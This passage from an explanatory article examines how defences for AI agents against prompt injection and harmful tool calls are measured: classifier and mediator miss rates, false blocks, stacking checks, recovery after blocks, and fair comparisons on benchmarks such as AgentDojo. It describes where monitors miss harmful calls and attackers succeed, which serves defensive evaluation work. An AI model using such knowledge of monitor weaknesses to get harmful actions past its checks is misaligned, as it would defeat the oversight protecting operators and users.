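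| Harmless calls | 99,900 | about 400 | about 99,500 |

About 400 of the 483 blocks, or roughly four in five, are false. If 1 call in 100 were harmful, only about a third of the same mediator's blocks would be false. An operator therefore can't judge a mediator by its share of false blocks without knowing how often the agent attempts something harmful.

A second check could catch some of the 17 harmful calls that got through. If it also misses 17%, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the two together miss

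0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 2.9%

If both checks miss exactly the same calls, adding the second leaves the miss rate at 17%. Independent checks are hard to build, since two checks may make the same mistake on the same ambiguous request. Anthropic argues that its injection detector and its classifier "compound". This is plausible because they read different text, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for the two together.

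Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 paid testers offers one real comparison of the testers' errors with the classifier's. If those errors had been independent, about 100 dangerous commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers were therefore more likely to miss a dangerous command when the classifier had also missed it, which is when the operator would have needed them most.

The second check also adds false blocks. If either check can stop a call, and each independently blocks 0.4% of calls by mistake, the chance of at least one false block in the 200-call session rises from 55% to about 80%.

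### What a block costs

After a false block, an agent may only need to retry, as is usually the case in auto mode, but how well it recovers depends partly on the information the mediator returns. Sankar and colleagues report that agents went on to complete 48 blocked actions in an acceptable form when LeanGuard's refusals included explanations, and 34 when the refusals came without them. Four of the five models completed more tasks with the explanations, but the largest completed fewer.

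In *APPA*, how an agent recovers from a block matters more than the block itself. The full design uses temporary copies of the agent to read private data and suggests remedies when the agent is blocked. On a benchmark of company tasks, one agent completed 35.0% of its work without the suggested remedies and 56.5% without the temporary copies. No attack succeeded in either case, so attack success rates alone would not have shown the difference.

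In Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent, the agent under attack completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it. With Progent, it also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the policy and then checked whether to update it after each tool call.

The added time varies widely between designs. On 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* reports an average of 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with its own mediator and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. ToolFence is faster because ordinary code approves the calls that match its plan, and a model reviews only the others. The paper's token counts leave out any model calls that a defence makes for itself, so they understate what an operator would pay. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a mediator that used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on AgentDojo. Progent used more than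 twice as many as that mediator.

Most published evaluations leave out the false-block rate, the share of legitimate actions that a defence stops, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Yet a defence that stops 95% of attacks would be impractical if it also stopped 40% of legitimate actions. Even when small tests report the rate, they leave a lot of uncertainty. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 9.2%, and few operators would put up with a mediator that blocked 9.2% of legitimate actions.

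### Which comparisons are fair

The safest comparison runs the same agent with and without a defence, on the same tasks and attacks. A team can also compare several defences fairly if it tests them all this way. *NOMOS* did this with a rule-based mediator and AgentDojo's own defences. Without a defence, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. Defences that only change the prompt left the rate above 30%. The tool filter cut it to 11.8%, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell by 20.8 percentage points. The mediator cut attack success to zero, and the completion rate fell by 8.3 points. That drop was only four of 48 runs, though, and the researchers were testing their own design on one model and one of AgentDojo's settings.

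Ma and colleagues offer the best comparison of rules with flow tracking, because they tested both on five models with fixed and adaptive attacks. CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall but usually reduced task completion the most, while Progent reduced it much less. Flow tracking doesn't always cause large losses, since ROPE, which like CaMeL tracks where data came from, reduced task completion only a little. Ma and colleagues helped develop ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

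*PACE* (2026) sets a good standard for such tests. The researchers fixed the policies before the final runs, reported each benchmark separately and counted the runs that failed for technical reasons.

Figures from different papers are much harder to compare. Even without a defence, the attack success rate on AgentDojo has ranged from 0.3% to more than 50%, depending on the agent and the attack. When the rate starts at 0.3%, a defence has almost no room to lower it. Products also change, so a result for auto mode in March doesn't describe the version from August.

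Differences of a few points may come from details that nobody meant to test. Bounite and Iklassov found that listing the same tools in a different order changed the attack success rate by up to 19 points. Two agents were 0.4 points apart with one order and 12.6 points apart with the other. The measured benefit of one defence fell from 4.5 points to 1.8 when only a random setting in the benchmark's software changed.

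Model judges' verdicts can also depend on the order of the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov showed seven judges the same evidence about 98 proposed actions in different orders. Six judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh did so on 7%. Asking a judge three times, reordering the evidence each time, and acting only when the answers agreed cut contradictory decisions to 2% or less. But it tripled the number of model calls and left 5% to 65% of the actions undecided, depending on the judge.

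Auto mode's 17% and Progent's 1.0% measure different things, so they don't show that rules are 17 times safer. The 17% is the share of harmful calls that auto mode missed when an agent was trying to help, while the 1.0% is the share of whole runs in which an attacker got what they wanted. A fair test would give both mediators the same proposed calls, harmful and harmless, and the information each normally receives.
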